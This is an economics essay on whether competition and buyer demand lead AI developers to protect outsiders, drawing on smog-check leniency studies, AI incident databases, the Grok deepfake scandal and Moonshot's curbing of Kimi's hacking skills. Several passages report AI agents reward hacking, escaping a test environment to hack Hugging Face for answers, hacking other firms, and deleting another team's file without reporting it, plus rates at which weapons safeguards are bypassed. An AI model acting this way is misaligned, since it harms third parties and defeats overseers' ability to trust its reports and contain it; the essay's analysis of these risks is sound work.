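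*e* can be large even when the probability of harm is very small. Suppose a model release adds a 1 in 100,000 chance that 10 million people die. The expected loss is 100 deaths, which would justify an expensive safeguard. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is one death, and if it is 1 in 1,000, 10,000 deaths. No one can tell from current evidence which of these probabilities is closest. The uncertainty affects how much a safeguard is worth but not who would benefit from it.

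### Losses that pass through prices

AI also makes some people poorer by changing prices. Data centres' demand for memory raises the price of memory chips for phone makers. Suppose the memory in a phone used to cost 40 and now costs 60. Someone who buys the phone pays 20 more and the chip maker receives 20 more, so the buyer's loss is real but the total is unchanged. Some people will not buy a phone at the new price. In a competitive market, the chips that would have gone into their phones go to data centres willing to pay more.

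If fumes from a power station that supplies a data centre make a neighbour ill, that loss counts towards *e*, because nobody gains the health that the neighbour loses. Higher chip prices are a pecuniary externality, like a rival's lost sale, and do not by themselves count towards *e*.

Lost jobs are the most important example. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers with AI "is not itself an externality", but argue that it can cause externalities. If AI makes the same skills less valuable in many occupations at once, displaced workers have fewer jobs to move to, and their experience is wasted. Governments may also collect less payroll tax just when more people need support.

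Invented figures can make the tax argument exact. Suppose a worker is paid 40, the least they would accept for the job, the employer pays another 10 in payroll tax, and software that does the job equally well costs 45 to run. The employer saves 5 by switching to software, the government loses 10 in tax, and the worker is no worse off. Society is therefore 5 worse off, because it has replaced labour that cost 40 with software that costs 45. If the software cost 30, the switch would save society 10, even though the government would still lose its tax.

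A charge on developers equal to all the wages workers lose would therefore be too high, because it would discourage even the switch that saves society 10. The workers' losses still matter, but the case for helping them rests mainly on fairness, and retraining or income support may be a better remedy than a higher price for AI.

Higher electricity bills involve both kinds of loss. Faivre and Cen cite the utility AEP Ohio, which told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. These households are nearly the whole public, and the firms that bought AI services lost no more than anyone else who pays for power. To the extent that bills rose because more customers were competing for the same power, the companies that generate it gained what households lost.

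But utilities also build lines and power stations for data centres that may use less power than expected, and regulators sometimes let them recover the cost from other customers. The data centre then pays less than the cost of serving it, so it has a reason to request too much capacity. Ohio now targets this inefficient part of the increase by making large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

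### How often is the victim an outsider?

Several studies have used public databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on news reports, to count victims. These studies generally sort victims by whether they used the system, which is not quite the same as whether they bought it. For example, a shopper who talks to a shop's chatbot is a user but has no contract with the developer of the model behind it.

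For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read reports of 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents harmed people or groups who had not used the system. The most common cause was malicious use, such as fraud or fake pornography, which played a part in 198 incidents (40 per cent). When users themselves were harmed, the most common cause was false output. That pattern fits the theory well, because false output is the defect buyers have most reason to complain about.

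Counts that cover all kinds of AI give a less clear answer. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents and found harm to members of the public in 39 per cent, to users in 35 per cent and to vulnerable people in 34 per cent. One incident can harm more than one group, so adding these figures would not give the share that harmed outsiders. "The public" here means people harmed during ordinary activities that they cannot avoid, such as walking down a street or dealing with a government office. Users were among the victims in 76 per cent of incidents where a large technology company had both built and run the system.

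Velázquez and colleagues had earlier found the opposite of Li's result. They used language models to classify 639 incidents, the vast majority of which harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easier to hurt other people on purpose. That is plausible, but different definitions may also explain some of it. Li and colleagues found that harms to autonomy, which include impersonation, fell on outsiders in all but one case, whereas in *AI Harmonics* (2025) users suffer more of these harms than any other group, with 29 cases against 15 for artists and other creators.

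All these counts depend on what journalists choose to report. Li and colleagues expect the databases to contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfakes, and too few harms that build up slowly, such as environmental damage. Richards and colleagues add that almost all the reports are in English. Buyers' losses may be especially easy to miss, since a firm that receives bad code can fix it without telling anyone. A count also gives one fake picture the same weight as a leak affecting 10 million people. The studies support the claim that outsiders are a large share of the recorded victims, and probably a majority where generative AI is involved, but they cannot measure outsiders' share of the total damage.

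Allmendinger and colleagues come closer to asking whether the cost returns to the companies responsible. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. A harm to strangers therefore has to be disclosed only if it could cost the company enough to matter to investors. They matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies that had provided or used the AI, and checked whether each company had mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In half the cases it had done neither. The share depended on who was harmed:

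| Who was harmed | Incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| Individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Groups of people | 53% |
| Society as a whole | 78% |

Companies had disclosed the type of risk in 67 per cent of incidents where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2 per cent of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Overall, the share of incidents whose type of risk companies never mentioned fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But for harms to public information, democracy and power, the share since 2024 was still 96 per cent.

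This suggests that companies do not expect to pay for the most widely spread harms. The evidence is indirect, because Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what incidents cost them. A company as large as Alphabet could pay for an incident in full and still consider the cost too small to mention. The sample leaves out companies that file no such reports, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

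### Benefits to people who paid nothing

Outsiders also gain from AI, though incident databases, which record harm, have no entries for break-ins that were prevented. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that AI helps people find and fix software flaws "faster than ever". The project that maintains the core of Linux, a free operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. Anyone whose phone or bank relies on Linux is safer as a result, whether or not they have paid for AI. AI developers could charge the people who used their models to find the flaws, but not everyone else who benefited.

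Many other benefits reach outsiders through prices. If AI lets a translation agency cut its fees, its customers gain and rival translators lose business. If *e* excludes higher memory chip prices, it should also exclude most of this gain. The scientific discoveries that Korinek and Balwit mention are different, because one person's use of a discovery doesn't leave less of it for others.

Attackers and defenders can use the same skill at finding flaws, so it is hard to say whether outsiders gain or lose from it overall. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more at first, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. A flat charge on every use of a model would not help much, because a volunteer using a paid model to repair Linux would have to pay it, while a criminal running a downloaded model at home probably would not.

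## What happens in other markets when buyer and seller gain at others' expense?

When a safeguard protects only third parties and makes the product worse for the buyer, sellers who compete for buyers should be tempted to drop it. Vehicle emissions tests, or smog checks, are a good way to test this prediction. Many American states require car owners to have their cars' exhaust tested and let private garages do the testing. The owner chooses and pays the garage, but if it passes a car that pollutes too much, the pollution harms everyone who breathes the air.

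### Why smog checks isolate the problem

Smog checks raise the usual worry about credence goods, that a garage could fail a clean car to sell a repair. But the owner of a dirty car gains little from an honest test. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, notes that the test and any exhaust repairs have little or no private value to motorists, who want a pass because they need one to register the car. A strict test therefore has a positive *e* and, for the owner of a dirty car, a negative *b*.

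The owner also learns the result at once. In most expert services, poor quality can harm outsiders because the buyer failed to notice it. A motorist with a false pass knows they got what they wanted, so better information for the buyer would not help anyone else. Safety checks are less clear-cut, because a driver with bad brakes may be the one who crashes.

### What motorists reward

California's officials used to test about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside. The results did not affect the drivers, so the officials had no reason to help them pass. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that motorists can generally give private garages such a reason. Inspectors at these garages cut the failure rate from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent. The exception was newer cars tested by dealers while a warranty covered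 exhaust repairs. These cars were no less likely to fail than at the roadside, and their owners would not have had to pay for the repair.

Hubbard's later paper found that motorists were more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car, which helps explain why a garage would turn down repair work. The paper covers motorists in Fresno, California, who had a test at one of 29 neighbouring garages in 1992. Among those who had used one of these garages two years earlier, 72 per cent went back to the same one if it had passed their car, and 56 per cent if it had failed it. A model that also allows for prices and types of garage gives 70 and 54 per cent, so a pass made a return visit about 30 per cent more likely.

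Motorists also seemed to know which garages were lenient. Hubbard estimates that an independent garage that failed 24 per cent of cars would get half as many customers as a similar one that failed 16 per cent. This estimate is less certain, because garages that fail few cars may attract people for other reasons. If it is right, motorists found the lenient garages even though California's regulators had stopped anyone from publishing garages' failure rates. Publishing the rates would have made this easier.

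According to Hubbard, customers have this much influence when they can easily switch sellers, when they think sellers differ a lot, and when they distrust even the seller they chose. Such customers would keep sellers honest in health care or ordinary car repair, but in smog checks their pressure makes the tests less accurate, and regulators try to weaken it.

### How garages responded to a stricter limit

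On 1 April 2003, New York State lowered its limits for two pollutants. The change was largest for cars from the model years 1983 to 1990, and Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, examined 212,802 tests of these cars from the three months on either side of it. They counted only each car's first reported test of the year, before the garage could have repaired it in response to a failure:

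| Reading on the first reported test | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Clean enough for the new limits | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Clean enough for the old limits only | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Too dirty for either | 14.7% | 15.0% |

With honest tests, the middle group should have stayed at about 14.5 per cent, and all of those cars should now have failed. Instead, more than half seem to have been recorded as clean enough to pass as soon as failing became possible.

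Owners are unlikely to have had their cars repaired in advance. The shift appeared in the first hour of business on 1 April, whereas repairs take time to arrange and would have spread the change over days or weeks. Owners also had little reason to repair early, because a second test after a repair was free.

But garages had an easy way to cheat. An inspector could stop a test twice without reporting it, and so see that a car was about to fail. The inspector could then use a fuel additive, divert some of the exhaust or test a cleaner car in its place. Many of the new readings were far below the limit, which Pierce and Snyder think is a sign of substituted cars. They could not prove that any particular test was false, but such a sudden change is hard to explain without cheating.

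### What more competition does

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 New York facilities between 2007 and 2010. By then the state was testing newer cars through their onboard computers, a method that is harder to cheat on than a tailpipe test. For each facility, they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles.

One more rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. That is equivalent to about one in every 100 cars that failed, since 93 per cent passed anyway. *When good service means bad behavior* (2012), a press release from the University of Southern California, puts the total at up to 39,000 cars in the state and quotes Bennett as saying that competition works by "giving customers what they want, and sometimes doing so is bad for others".

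Garages may cluster in places where cars are cleaner, so the association alone would be weak evidence. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for the effect where competition should matter and where it should not:

- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby.
- The effect appeared in cars from model years up to 2000, whose test was easier to manipulate, but hardly at all in newer ones.
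- Garages in their first year responded more strongly than established ones.
- Rivals made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch.

Differences in the cars could not easily explain all four results. The effect also persisted despite the threat of punishment. In 2010 alone, New York inspected every facility at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

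The effect is much larger where competition is new. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may test cars in each town, and it let an extra firm into 13 local markets. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, compared the same cars at the same stations before and after. The pass rate for smog checks on older cars rose from 90 per cent by about 5 points, so stations rejected about half as many dirty cars. The rise began about six months before the new firm opened, perhaps because the existing stations were already building a reputation for easy passes.

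Most of the change came when a monopoly gained its first rival. This may explain why the effect in New York was so small, since many garages there already had several competitors. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, Chile, they also found almost no effect, even though other evidence suggests that stations there cheat.

Their model shows why two stations may both cheat when both would earn more by being honest. Suppose 100 drivers must each pay 30 for a test, and a lenient station expects to lose 6 per customer in penalties. If the stations behave alike, they split the drivers equally. If only one is lenient, it gets 75 of them, and the rest go to the honest station to avoid the queue. These figures are invented, but the structure is theirs:

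| One station's earnings | If its rival is honest | If its rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| It is honest | 1,500 | 750 |
| It is lenient | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Each station earns more by being lenient, whatever its rival does, so both are lenient and each earns 1,200 instead of the 1,500 it would earn if both were honest. If the penalty were 12, each would do best to copy the other, so both could end up honest or both lenient. Only a penalty above 15, half the price of the test, would make honesty the better choice whatever the rival did. A single firm that owned both stations would be honest even at a penalty of 6, because drivers would have nowhere else to go and cheating would only add to its costs. Barahona and colleagues therefore propose giving each local market to one operator, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do.

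After Sweden ended the state's monopoly on vehicle inspections, stations opened closer to where people lived, a benefit that Habte (2018), in *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, values at about 100 kronor for the average consumer. Competition also led to longer opening hours. But Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, examined 22.5 million tests from 2010 to 2015 and found that stations in more competitive areas were more lenient, even though Sweden had designed its rules to discourage leniency.

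### How much harm the false passes do

A false pass harms outsiders only if a failure would have led to a cleaner car. This is doubtful in California. Hubbard found little evidence that repairs after a failed test had lasting effects. According to Barahona and colleagues, Sanders and Sandler later found that such repairs made no measurable difference to air pollution in the state.

The evidence from Chile suggests the opposite. A car that failed one year was 10 percentage points more likely to pass the next, which suggests that the repairs lasted. Air monitors in towns that gained a competitor recorded about 20 per cent more fine-particle pollution. That increase seems large for a change that let about one more old car in 20 pass, even if those cars were among the dirtiest, so the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size.

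The pass rate for Chile's safety checks also rose by about 5 points, but Barahona and colleagues found no effect on accidents. One explanation they offer is that drivers learn about a fault even when the station passes the car, and then fix it or drive more carefully. Drivers have a reason to do this for bad brakes but not for a dirty exhaust.

### When competition reduces misconduct

Competition does not always make companies behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research finding that companies under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Companies that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only for those facing competition.

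These results are compatible with the smog-check studies if competition strengthens the incentives customers already create. Having other companies to choose from makes it easier for customers to punish one whose conduct they dislike, but it also makes it easier for motorists to find a lenient garage. The effect of competition then depends on whether customers object to the misconduct, and harm to strangers may bother them a great deal or not at all.

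Sellers' own feelings may matter too. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response, or if firms react to new rivals by serving a niche. A mechanic is probably less troubled by passing a car that slightly exceeds emissions limits than by an act with a visible victim.

### What happens when the customer no longer chooses the inspector

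Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat buy inspections much as motorists do. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

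Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
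- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

The other plants kept the old system, and the engineers checked a sample of them too. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent.

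Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the new system didn't work only by attracting more honest people. Those plants also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

This is the strongest evidence here that the seller's incentives cause the harm, because plants were assigned to the new system at random. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. Better pay and the threat of a second reading may have mattered as much. Honest readings also had an effect because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or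 electricity of about one plant in ten. Anyone designing audits of AI developers would need to consider all these conditions, including who pays the auditor.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer whose customers dislike refusals and can easily switch faces the same basic pressure as a garage in Fresno. The New York results suggest that new developers with few customers may face the most pressure. In Chile, most of the damage came when the first rival entered, so one more developer might make little difference in a market that already has several.

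The effect is probably not the same size in the market for language models. A pass is the whole product in a smog check, whereas someone choosing a language model also cares about its ability, speed and price, and most buyers do not want to hurt anyone. New York fixed the price of a test, which left garages few ways to compete besides leniency. But garages in Fresno could set their own prices, from about $20 to $65, and failing a motorist's car still deterred that motorist from returning as much as charging $22 more would have.

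This pressure can exist even when buyers don't want the harm. Motorists who don't want dirty air still want to avoid a repair bill. Similarly, if a strict filter blocks a chemistry teacher's questions, the teacher has a reason to switch to a more permissive model, regardless of what else that model will answer. The strength of the pressure will depend on how often safeguards get in the way of ordinary customers.

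The case for a monopoly is also weaker in AI. A testing station with no competitors gains nothing from leniency because every driver must use it by law. But nobody has to buy a language model, so even a developer without rivals could sell more, or charge more, by removing a safeguard that its customers dislike.

Outsiders are better protected from garages than from AI developers in one respect. A garage that passes a car that pollutes too much breaks the law and risks its licence, and officials can test the same car again. An AI developer may break no rule by loosening a filter, and no test comparable to an exhaust reading shows how much harm the change will do.

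## Would buyers' own demand protect outsiders from AI?

Buyers might protect strangers from AI even if no law requires it, because few people who pay for a language model want it to hurt anyone. The owner of a polluting car, by contrast, wants an easy smog check. Some AI buyers will pay to protect strangers, and some are potential victims themselves. Training that stops a model from cheating its user may also make it safer for everyone else, and buyers and developers can write contracts that promise money to outsiders.

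### When the same training protects both

Buyers want an AI agent to do its task without reward hacking, the developers' term for finding a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job. If training reduces a model's tendency to cheat in general, outsiders will also benefit from the training that buyers pay for. Cawley (2026) links small misdeeds to larger ones in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

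Some evidence supports this link. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. A month earlier, a group of OpenAI's agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test had broken out of a test environment and hacked an outside company, the AI model host Hugging Face, to look for the answers.

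The security firm Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of models on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which buyers dislike, and how often a model's safeguards fail when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons, which mainly concerns strangers. Three of the newest models have scores on all of these:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chance that one attempt gets past the chemical safeguards | Chance that one attempt gets past the biological safeguards |
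|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, as the optimistic view predicts. But three models from two developers are a small sample, and OpenAI may have worked harder on each problem separately. The gap between the best and worst model also shrinks from tenfold for cheating to about twofold for biological weapons.

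A low average failure rate also protects buyers better than it protects outsiders. An agent that cheats in 1 run in 100 is fairly reliable for its buyer. But someone who wants a chemical weapon can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. The developer could stop the attempts by closing the account, but only if it notices them.

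A model that never cheats its user may still be dangerous to others, because it will faithfully help a fraudster unless it has learned to refuse. Cheating can also benefit the user. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team still needed and did not report the deletion. If both teams work for the same company, that company bears the loss and has a reason to complain. But the buyer has less reason to complain if the file belongs to a stranger, because it gets the space it asked for and someone else bears the loss.

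Models from OpenAI and Anthropic take the top seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test. Yet Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from both companies had hacked into other firms from supposedly secure internal environments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks that summer, and all five cheated, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The newest models may well be better, but a high ranking does not guarantee that a model is safe for outsiders.

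It is too early to say whether buyers will reward the models that did well, since the tracker is only days old. Earlier sales are not encouraging. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it could not meet demand. Moonshot's models have some of the worst results for cheating in Gray Swan's test. Buyers in July did not have that information, and they may have chosen K3 for its ability or price. Gray Swan's results could change businesses' choices by showing which agents fake their work, but businesses will look first at the column covering behavior that affects them.

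### What a contract can promise to strangers

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball, whom Scientific American names as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, proposes using contracts to settle who pays when an AI agent harms a bystander. For example, hidden instructions in something an agent reads might cause it to lose a stranger's money. AI systems acting for the developer and the business using the agent would negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use, estimating the risk to bystanders and setting terms for compensating them. A florist might get generous cover from the developer, while a hospital would have to bear more of the risk itself. Cloud computing companies already cover their customers' losses from low-risk uses. Developers that joined the system would gain protection from lawsuits.

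A clause like this could be as effective as a charge on the developer. In the earlier software example, the developer would use the large model for every job if the contract made it compensate the shop's customers for leaks. But the shop would pay 21 more and gain nothing for itself. Unless the shop cares about its customers or expects them to sue, it will prefer a contract without the clause.

A commenter on Ball's essay made a similar objection, writing that contracts are voluntary and that the main question is what a developer at fault owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. Ball does suggest that lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance. Those terms could protect strangers well, but the protection would come from lawmakers, not from buyers' demand. The terms would also have to be thorough, because anyone the contract left out might be unable to sue the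 developer.

Ball concedes that his system probably does not cover catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a drug company accidentally starts while doing research with an AI scientist. He doubts that any kind of liability would do much about these, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. For the long term, he suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards aimed only at catastrophic risks.

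### Buyers who care about strangers

A buyer does not have to be a saint to pay for other people's safety. Suppose buyers give a stranger's loss a fraction *a* of the weight they give their own, and count this concern separately from *b*. They will then pay for a safeguard if

*b* + *a* × *e* ≥ *k*.

The earlier safeguard costs 10, saves the buyer 4 and saves strangers 50. Buyers will pay for it if they care about a stranger's loss at least 12% as much as their own (*a* ≥ 0.12).

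Verification helps these buyers protect strangers because they can choose safer models by comparing published misuse scores, but a would-be poisoner could also use the scores to decide which model to try.

A buyer's choice of model protects outsiders most when the buyer's own use would do the harm. A shop that pays for the large model, for example, protects its own customers. One buyer's choice does much less when the danger comes from other users. If a chemistry teacher who would never use a model to hurt anyone switches to a stricter one, she makes nobody directly safer. Her switch only moves one subscription from a lenient developer to a careful one.

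Buyers can still influence a developer if enough of them cancel, which is the idea behind a boycott. Suppose a developer whose customers all pay the same price drops a filter. If 30 customers leave in protest and 50 join because the model now does what they want, the developer gains 20 customers. A boycott deters it only if the customers who leave are worth more to it than those who join. Even if boycotts deterred most developers, outsiders could still be harmed if one developer chose to serve the customers the others refused.

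Large organisations have more influence because they can make a safeguard a condition of a big order. A government buyer also has a direct reason to do so, since the outsiders at risk include its own citizens. Similarly, another reader of Ball's essay says that American carmakers have to meet international standards for safe software, with a partly independent assessment, to export their cars and avoid obvious legal exposure. People on the road benefit, but the carmakers are responding to the law as well as to demand.

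There is little direct evidence of what AI buyers would pay for strangers' safety. Concern for others is common enough that *a* should not be set at zero, but the buyers who matter most for misuse care least about others.

### When the victims are also customers

A catastrophe would hurt customers along with everyone else, but each customer would bear too little of the loss to justify paying for a major safeguard alone. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $8 trillion, spread evenly over eight billion people, so that each person would lose $1,000. A safeguard that cuts the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000 is worth $8 billion to everyone together and $1 to each person. If it costs $50 million, it is well worth buying for the world as a whole, but a customer who paid for it alone would receive only $1 of the benefit.

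Competition can remove a safeguard that every subscriber wants, even when subscribers could split its cost. A developer with 100 million subscribers could pay for the safeguard by charging each of them 50 cents, half of what it is worth to them. But a subscriber who switches to a cheaper rival saves the 50 cents and is still protected as long as the developer keeps the safeguard.

The calculation changes when lives are at stake, because executives may care a great deal about their own survival, especially if they are rich and expect to live for decades.

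How far fear of death restrains executives depends on what they would lose by delaying. Suppose an executive would pay $1 billion to stay alive and would lose $100 million by delaying a new model that might kill everyone. A purely selfish executive should delay only if the chance of that outcome is above 1 in 10. Suppose also that the delay would cost the world $100 billion in lost benefits, and value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries. The delay is then worthwhile for the world if the chance is above 1 in 80,000. Fear of death would deter executives from the largest risks, but they could still accept a risk thousands of times higher than the world should.

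The gap may be even wider in practice, because waiting does little for an executive's own safety if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. The executive may also think the danger is exaggerated. But many executives care about their families, their reputations and other people, so a purely selfish calculation overstates the gap for some of them.

Employees usually have less money at stake in a release and may be more willing to object, but they also have less power to stop it. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) mentions a policy executive at OpenAI who spoke out against a planned mode for sexual conversations. OpenAI fired the executive but said the objection was not the reason.

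### Did users leave Grok?

In the scandal over Grok's images in early 2026, users made heavy use of a product that was openly hurting strangers. On 29 December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X got a feature that altered photos of real people, and Grok would undress them on request, according to Newswav. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children, SpaceDaily reports. The New York Times (2026) gave a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million images of women.

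The number of people using Grok grew. Kantrowitz reports that daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January, just as the news broke. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts Grok's share of daily chatbot users at 12 per cent in December and 15.2 per cent in January. Its share had been growing before then, but by only about one percentage point a month.

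People may have come to Grok for reasons other than the sexual images. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) suspected that promotion on X was the biggest reason for the growth. Some people probably also downloaded the app out of curiosity. But if any users left in protest, more new ones joined.

X restricted the feature anyway. On 9 January it limited photo editing to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical blocks on edits that undressed people. For the five days in between, X charged for the ability to make these images, and the victims got none of the money. In February Reuters found that Grok's account on X had stopped making such images, but that the separate chatbot still made them.

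Governments had reacted quickly. Between X's two sets of limits, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). LexisNexis' *How Grok pushed deepfake “nudification” mainstream* (2026) lists further investigations across Europe and in India and Malaysia, and several countries banned Grok. Use was rising, so public outrage and the threat of penalties explain X's limits better than a loss of customers does.

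Downloads did fall later, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Social Media Today. The fall came after X had put some of Grok's functions behind a subscription, and Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* attributes the fading interest to the limits. If that is right, some users left because Grok had become less useful to them, rather than as a delayed boycott. The theory predicts this for a safeguard with a negative *b*. Downloads may also have fallen partly because the story left the news. Few users had a subscription to cancel in protest, since only 0.174 per cent of 260,000 Americans surveyed in the second quarter of 2026 paid for Grok.

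Many of the people in the images were probably X users themselves. Being customers gave these victims little protection, because closing an account could not stop a stranger from altering a photo that the stranger had already saved.

The reason the safeguards were so weak is harder to establish. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed, as European Union law requires, mentioned Grok as a risk. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed its guardrails, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. She links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's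 value.

The evidence does not confirm the suspicion that xAI planned the scandal, since the company's tiny safety team could be the result of haste or neglect. It does support the view that xAI put growth ahead of strangers' safety. The company treated the volume of images as a success. At a staff meeting in February, an xAI executive said that Grok had made 6 billion images in 30 days, six times as many as Google's tool.

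The EU's investigation was still open in early December 2026. That week, an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect, with fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

### Why did Moonshot weaken its own model?

In October 2026, by contrast, Moonshot AI tried to limit misuse of an improved version of K3 by removing material that would have made it better at cyberattacks. The company did this before publishing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised to publish them by 4 November.

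Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains how. Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose as its training continued, and traced this to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint. To succeed, the model had to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of two other models:

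| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so attackers still got a much better tool than Moonshot had offered in July. Forkast reports that K3 completed none of 41 tasks of this kind in an official evaluation, while most of the American models with strong hacking skills completed about 20.

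Moonshot says it does not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This shows concern for outsiders, and the company acted on it by curbing the new model's hacking ability and publishing a comparison. It also argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review, which would explain why it did not try to remove the ability entirely.

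Moonshot also had political reasons. A week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find security flaws. The proposal alone probably didn't cause the removal, because Moonshot had to choose its training data before training the model, but the company may have expected the rules. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of Chinese developers over cybersecurity and links to a report that Moonshot plans to go public. Moonshot therefore had good reason to look responsible to officials and investors.

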